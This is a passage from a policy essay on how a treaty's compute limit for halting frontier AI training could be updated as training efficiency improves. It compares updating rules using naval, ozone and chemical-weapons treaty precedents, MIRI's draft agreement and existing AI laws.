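Under the 1990 protocol, explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second counted as one test, and their yields were added together. Similar limits on distance and time would not work for AI training, because parts of one run can be on different continents and months apart.

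The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better precedent for algorithmic efficiency. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000, and capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in five navies. It measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war, with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Navies soon built cruisers up to the limit. Engineers saved weight through welding and lighter machinery and used the savings for weapons, armour or speed, so later ships could be more powerful without being heavier.

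The definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to be about 8,000. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by counting carriers of every size. Cheating was harder to fix, because states declared the tonnage of their new ships but nobody had a right to inspect them. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit.

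The Washington treaty also let navies add up to 3,000 tons to each existing battleship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions it barred them from fitting heavier guns or thicker side armour. MIRI's separate limit on post-training resembles the 3,000-ton allowance. The restriction on the purpose of modifications would be harder to copy, because an observer can tell a gun from a protective deck but cannot easily tell which new abilities a change in a model's weights has produced.

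The Washington Naval Treaty's drafters expected technology to change and scheduled a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The treaty ended because Japan came to resent having accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, not because ships improved. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. An AI agreement that froze an American lead could create the same resentment in China, even if its definition kept up with training methods.

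### Slow revisions and missing samples

These agreements had much more time to adapt than an AI agreement would. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, a fixed FLOP limit would loosen by the following factors in the time each process took.

| Process | Time | Loosening of a FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, from notification of a tighter limit to its effect | 6 months | 1.7 |
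| MTOPS limit, average time between revisions, 1993–2002 | 14 months | 3.5 |
| Novichoks, from proposal to effect | 20 months | 6 |
| HFCs, from adoption of the amendment to its entry into force | 26 months | 11 |
| MTOPS, from the critical study to the new unit | 10 years | over 50,000 |

Only the first would be tolerable if the safety margin were narrow, and it leaves out the negotiations before the vote. Scher and colleagues limit the number of states whose consent is needed so that their agreement can respond quickly. Their council, initially just the United States and China, might act faster than 193 states, but while it has only two members, either could block a decision. Russia's objection, by contrast, delayed the Novichok listing but did not defeat it, because the full conference could still decide.

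Chemicals and weapons also leave better evidence than training does. Kelle describes how OPCW experts collected samples after the attack on Skripal, and how several laboratories independently confirmed the poison's identity within six weeks of the attack. Seismometers in other countries can detect a large nuclear test without the testing country's permission, and a warship is hard to hide. A model's weights do not show how many operations were used to train it. If chemists discover that a list is incomplete, they can test old samples for the missing substance. If inspectors discover that they have been counting the wrong operations, they can recalculate the totals for past runs only if somebody kept the logs. Developers should therefore start keeping detailed logs when the agreement is signed, including for work that the definition does not yet count.

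## Rules for updating the definition automatically

An *updating rule* changes the definition after signature without a new treaty, as the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits does. Negotiators could choose from five kinds:

- A fixed schedule lists the reductions in the text, for example to a quarter of the previous limit every January.
- An efficiency formula lowers the limit by as much as the technical body finds that training methods have improved.
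- A frontier-relative limit is a share of the largest training run so far, or a set distance below the best model.
- A reference model, fixed on the day of activation, becomes the standard, and the agreement covers training that would produce anything more capable.
- A technical body revises the limit whenever it sees a reason to.

Heim and Koessler think regulators should be free to change even a limit that updates automatically, because regulators may learn more about which models are dangerous.

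### Running the efficiency formula

Suppose the limit at signature is 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could apply the formula as follows:

1. It trains a model with exactly 10^24 FLOP, using the best methods available, and records the model's score on an agreed test. This is the reference score.
2. A year later, it trains a series of models with the newest methods and finds the smallest amount of compute that reaches the reference score.
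3. It divides the previous year's amount by the new one. If 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP is now enough, the gain is 3.
4. It divides the limit by the gain, but never by more than five in one year. Any remaining gain carries over to the next year.

The table shows how the FLOP limit changes over five years if methods improve threefold a year (slow progress) or tenfold a year (fast progress). The fixed schedule divides the limit by four every year, however fast methods improve.

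| Years after signature | Formula, slow progress | Formula, fast progress | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 9.8 × 10^20 |

Safety depends on how capable a model the limit allows. The next table gives the effective compute of the largest permitted run after five years, as a multiple of its value at signature.

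| Rule | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 243 | 100,000 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.24 | 98 |
| Formula | 1 | 32 |

When progress is slow, the formula matches it exactly, while the schedule becomes four times stricter than intended. When progress is fast, both rules fall behind, though the formula does so only because of its yearly maximum. That maximum prevents a faulty or dishonest measurement from cutting the limit a thousandfold and stopping much lawful work. But it also slows recovery. If progress fell back to threefold a year after five fast years, the formula would need almost seven more years to catch up. If progress reached 60-fold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, the limit would be 144 times too loose after two years. Drafters could therefore require an emergency review whenever a gain exceeds the maximum.

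The formula also corrects the limit only once a year, so just before each update the limit is a year out of date. Measuring every three months would reduce that error from threefold to 1.3-fold under slow progress, and from tenfold to 1.8-fold under fast progress.

This procedure lets the technical body measure the gain without a prohibited training run, because reaching the reference score should never take more compute than the limit in force. The reference score also stays the same, so the test has to work at only one level of ability and doesn't become too easy as the frontier advances.

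Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers have not agreed which score to use, when in a model's development to measure it, or which ways of prompting the model to allow, and these choices can greatly change the measured gain. If the technical body used pretraining loss, for example, the formula would miss improvements in reinforcement learning. Outsiders also lack the access needed to check a company's figures. Heim and Koessler think a standardised measure could eventually become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, and a long standby period would give the technical body time to develop one. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly would use capability tests to recalibrate the compute threshold over time, though they reject such tests as the trigger for a pause.

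### Limits that follow the frontier

Regulators have a different reason to consider a moving threshold, which is that a fixed one covers more models as companies buy more chips. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models fixed thresholds would cover. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

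| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all models to date | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all models to date | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, all models to date | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row counts only one year's models, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The medians imply that developers will release about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, roughly three times as many as the frontier-relative threshold would capture that year. The forecast has weaknesses, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. Their database lists only notable models, so it misses many smaller ones. Their intervals contained every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the researchers fitted the model to data from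 those same years.

Holding the number of models steady suits a regulator with a fixed staff but would be the wrong aim for a halt. Suppose an agreement prohibits any run larger than a tenth of the largest so far. If the frontier grows fourfold a year, three years of standby raise the limit 64-fold. Methods improve at least 27-fold over the same period, so the effective compute of a permitted run rises more than 1,700-fold. A company could also raise everyone's limit with one enormous run, even a wasteful one. Once the halt began, the largest run would stop growing, so the limit would stay fixed when the agreement needed it to fall. Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. For superintelligence, the absolute amount matters.

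The nine-month lag that Lifland and colleagues propose for models used in AI research would also stop working nine months after a halt on training, because every lawful model would then be old enough to use.

The AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May, exempted closed models less powerful than the best openly published one. It would have covered fewer models each time somebody openly published a stronger one. Fixing the reference model on one date avoids this, and negotiators don't have to predict years ahead how capable models will be when the halt begins. But if that date were the announced start of the halt, companies would hurry to release their best models the day before. The text could instead use the best model in public use six months before the vote to activate the halt. Once a vote was expected, nobody could change which model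 that was.

A reference model alone doesn't give inspectors a number they can apply before a training run starts. The technical body could measure how much compute current methods need to match the reference model, as in the efficiency formula, and set the limit at that amount.

### Manipulation, disputes and defaults

The table compares the five rules on four practical points.

| Rule | Who can manipulate it | What happens in a dispute | Once the halt stops new training | If nobody acts |
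|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Nobody, after signature | There is no measurement to dispute | It continues, even if methods stop improving | The limit falls |
| Efficiency formula | Companies that hide their best methods | Each side can repeat the training runs | It works only if somebody still looks for better methods | The last limit stands |
| Share of the largest run | Anyone who can afford a larger run | Companies have to prove how much compute they used | The limit freezes | The last limit stands |
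| Reference model | Companies that release a stronger model before the date | Both sides test the same stored model | It works as long as the stored model and the tests do | The standard stays the same |
| Technical body | States that put pressure on its staff | States vote or veto | It depends on what evidence still arrives | The last limit stands |

The efficiency formula is hard to apply after activation because measuring the gain from better methods requires someone to find them, and the agreement restricts that research. The technical body could search for them itself, but its findings could leak. If nobody searched, the measured gain would be zero even if a secret laboratory were making progress.

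Scher and colleagues would have the technical body test models trained lawfully in the monitored band and use the results to decide whether to revise the limits. They expect this to keep the body "(somewhat) up to date". But developers may use only approved methods in that band, so the tests would detect improvements within those methods and better ways of prompting old models. They would not detect a newly invented method until someone was caught using it illegally. After activation, interviews with researchers and intelligence reports may therefore be better evidence of progress than any measurement the formula could use.

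A formula should also have a fallback for years when no measurement arrives. Without one, the last limit stands, and a state that wants a looser limit can get it by delaying the measurement. If the limit instead fell fivefold by default, a state that expected the measurement to lower it threefold would have no reason to obstruct, because obstruction would bring a stricter limit. The fixed schedule is therefore more useful as a backup to the formula than as a rule by itself.

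### Thirty days under MIRI's draft

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the director-general of the technical body can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change expires after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can veto the change.

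Suppose somebody publishes a method on 1 March that makes training ten times more efficient, and the director-general cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. If either government withholds its approval, the limit returns to 10^24 by the end of the month, even though the method is still public. By issuing the emergency order, the director-general has also publicized how well the method works. The draft doesn't specify whether the director-general could issue the same order again on the thirty-first day.

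Routine changes may be easier to keep than urgent ones. Article XIV allows the technical body to change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that a change stands unless a member objects. An emergency change, by contrast, lapses unless the members agree. However, Article III only allows the body to propose routine changes. If Article XIV prevails, a director-general facing a reluctant council would do better to label an urgent cut as routine. The final text should give both kinds of change the same default.

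Deadlock over the upper limit would do less harm than one might expect from the thirty-day rule. Whatever the official limit is, either government's inspectors can still refuse to approve runs that use the new method, and the technical body's power to pause a class of runs does not expire after thirty days. Neither safeguard applies below 10^22 FLOP, so if the council deadlocked over lowering that threshold, people could develop more capability unobserved each year.

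Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. They also worry that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit. Both concerns are reasonable, but the rule makes tightening the limit as hard as loosening it, and in this case leaving the limit unchanged effectively loosens it. The drafters could set a separate rule for each. An emergency cut could stay in force for a year unless both members voted to reverse it, with a maximum cut of tenfold to limit the damage from a bad decision. Raising the limit above its previous level would still need consensus.

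Under Miotti's 2023 treaty, member states would instead meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Scher and colleagues add a full review conference every three years, but acknowledge that this interval may need to be shorter.

### Review powers in existing AI law

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary, "in light of evolving technological developments". The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, which either can extend to six. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a model for quick revision, since Parliament doesn't have to approve each change. The Commission does not appear to have used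 this power to change the threshold, which is still 10^25 FLOP.

If the Commission does change the compute threshold, it may well raise it. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, so the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. Raising it is useful for supervision because it lets regulators concentrate on the newest models, but a halt that used the same rising threshold would permit more training each year.

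California's SB 53 gives its reviewers less power, because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. Starting no later than 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training that a definition would apply to them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed a state agency to set the threshold by regulation from 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

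The US executive order of October 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly. They were unchanged when President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. Heim and Koessler had recommended reviewing them at least every couple of months. These laws are new, and legislators had set their thresholds at or above the frontier of the time, so officials had little reason to hurry. Still, the record suggests that requiring officials to review a threshold may not lead them to change it, and that negotiators should decide in advance what happens when a review produces nothing.

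### How far a limit can fall

An updating rule can lower the legal limit indefinitely, but eventually the facilities it covers will be too small for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops being effective its enforcement breaking point. They divide enforcement into watching the chips in declared facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. Finding hidden chips fails first. The other two should still work when the limit is low, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and only a few factories make the chips.

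Their evidence comes partly from a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four that used less. Smaller data centres are also harder to pick out in electricity records. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power too.

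The lowest limit that inspectors can enforce against a cheat is the number of chips somebody could hide, multiplied by their speed and the time they stay hidden. At the working speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is 30 times MIRI's limit. Cutting the limit to 10^23 FLOP would not reduce the computation that hidden chips could perform, and would bind only developers who work in declared buildings or obey the law voluntarily. Better methods would also make the hidden chips more dangerous. After three years of threefold annual gains, the same secret run would match a run of more than 8 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods available at signature.

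The other numbers in the agreement would also have to fall. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster that governments must monitor shrinks as fast as methods improve. After five years of slow improvement, MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would fall to 0.07 of an H100, less computing power than one good gaming card. The reporting threshold would fall from 10^22 to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could reach overnight. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and do not think such monitoring would be morally desirable.

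The updating rule therefore needs a floor, based on what inspectors can enforce. When the formula gives a limit below the floor, the agreement should instead require some other measure, such as tighter research restrictions or fewer chips in unmonitored hands, because only honest developers would obey the lower limit. Negotiators can also lower the floor during standby. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if states track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. If tracking started at signature, fewer chips would be missing at activation.

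### Reasons to raise a limit

The danger of a given amount of compute depends on more than efficiency gains. Heim and Koessler would raise the limit if researchers learned that models within it are safer than they feared, since regulators chose a low number out of caution. Defences against cyberattacks might also improve faster than attacks, or there might be fewer hostile groups. Heim and Koessler therefore think the limit may have to fall as fast as efficiency improves, but no faster, and perhaps more slowly.

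Falling cost is a weaker reason to raise the limit. As chips become cheaper and methods better, more universities and small companies will approach the limit, and regulators may want to spare them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising it for this reason means accepting more risk. They suspect that the EU AI Act confuses cost with risk by listing "increased hardware efficiency" as grounds for an update. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^25 FLOP but don't make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

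A halt also needs a way to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines states raising the compute limit in steps as they meet agreed conditions. None of the treaties he examined specifies the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. He would judge a condition mainly by whether it tracks the real risk. He would then consider how much sovereignty it leaves to states, whether they can verify it, and whether it has a precedent.

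These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies confident that the limit would expire could spend the preceding years preparing to train. A council of experts could assess the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about how much risk to accept, or about whether unemployment matters as well as extinction. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for a fixed period, and an organisation founded at the start would use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing it.

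Reductions in the limit can be automatic, but increases should require a decision. A limit that is too low for a year delays useful work, whereas one that is too high could let somebody train a model that nobody can prove has been deleted. If raising the limit becomes practically impossible, though, a government that thinks the danger has passed may leave the agreement. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and requires the removal of its large chip clusters. Finke suggests four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to build, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

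An updating rule would also narrow the legal grounds for leaving the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change. An efficiency formula in the agreement would show that they foresaw better training methods.

### Changes that national law will recognise

An automatic change to a limit may bind governments without binding companies. The main American precedent is *NRDC v. EPA*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2006. The Montreal Protocol had phased out methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, but allowed exemptions for critical uses. The parties set the size and conditions of these exemptions in yearly decisions that no legislature ratified. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental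 Protection Agency (EPA) for allowing more new production than the parties' decisions permitted, given the large existing stocks.

The court ruled for the EPA, holding that the decisions were international commitments which American courts could not enforce as law. If they were law, Congress would in effect have handed legislative power to an international body, and the court doubted that the Constitution allowed this. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agreement. If the director-general cut the limit to 10^23 FLOP and an American company then trained a model with 5 × 10^23, the United States might breach the agreement while the company had broken no American law.

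Congress can prevent this by linking the two in advance. The Clean Air Act instructs the EPA to speed up the national phase-out of a substance whenever the Montreal Protocol's parties adopt a faster schedule. The EPA's regulation then binds companies. A statute for an AI agreement could likewise order an agency to adopt each new limit within a week. The statute would have to exempt the agency from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments, which takes months, because otherwise a thirty-day emergency cut would expire before it applied to anyone.

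A fixed schedule is the safest rule in this respect, because the legislature approves every number at the start. With an efficiency formula, the legislature approves the method of calculation, but an international body still supplies the measurements, and a company could challenge that. Revision by a technical body leaves the most to outsiders and is the easiest to challenge. MIRI's Article XIV goes further by letting amendments to the agreement itself take effect when the executive council reaches consensus, with no ratification step. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the obligations of every other member. If the US Senate had approved the treaty, they could also change it without asking the Senate again.

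The EU's founding treaties let the Council of the EU authorise a negotiator in advance to accept changes that an agreement's own body adopts by a simplified procedure. China's law on treaty-making, by contrast, requires the government to amend a treaty by broadly the same procedure it used to conclude it, so amending an important treaty requires returning to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. If Chinese officials regarded a new FLOP limit as an amendment, every cut to the limit could need that committee's approval. Negotiators should therefore write the power to change the limit, and the bounds on that power, into the text that legislatures ratify, so that a later cut applies the agreement instead of amending it.
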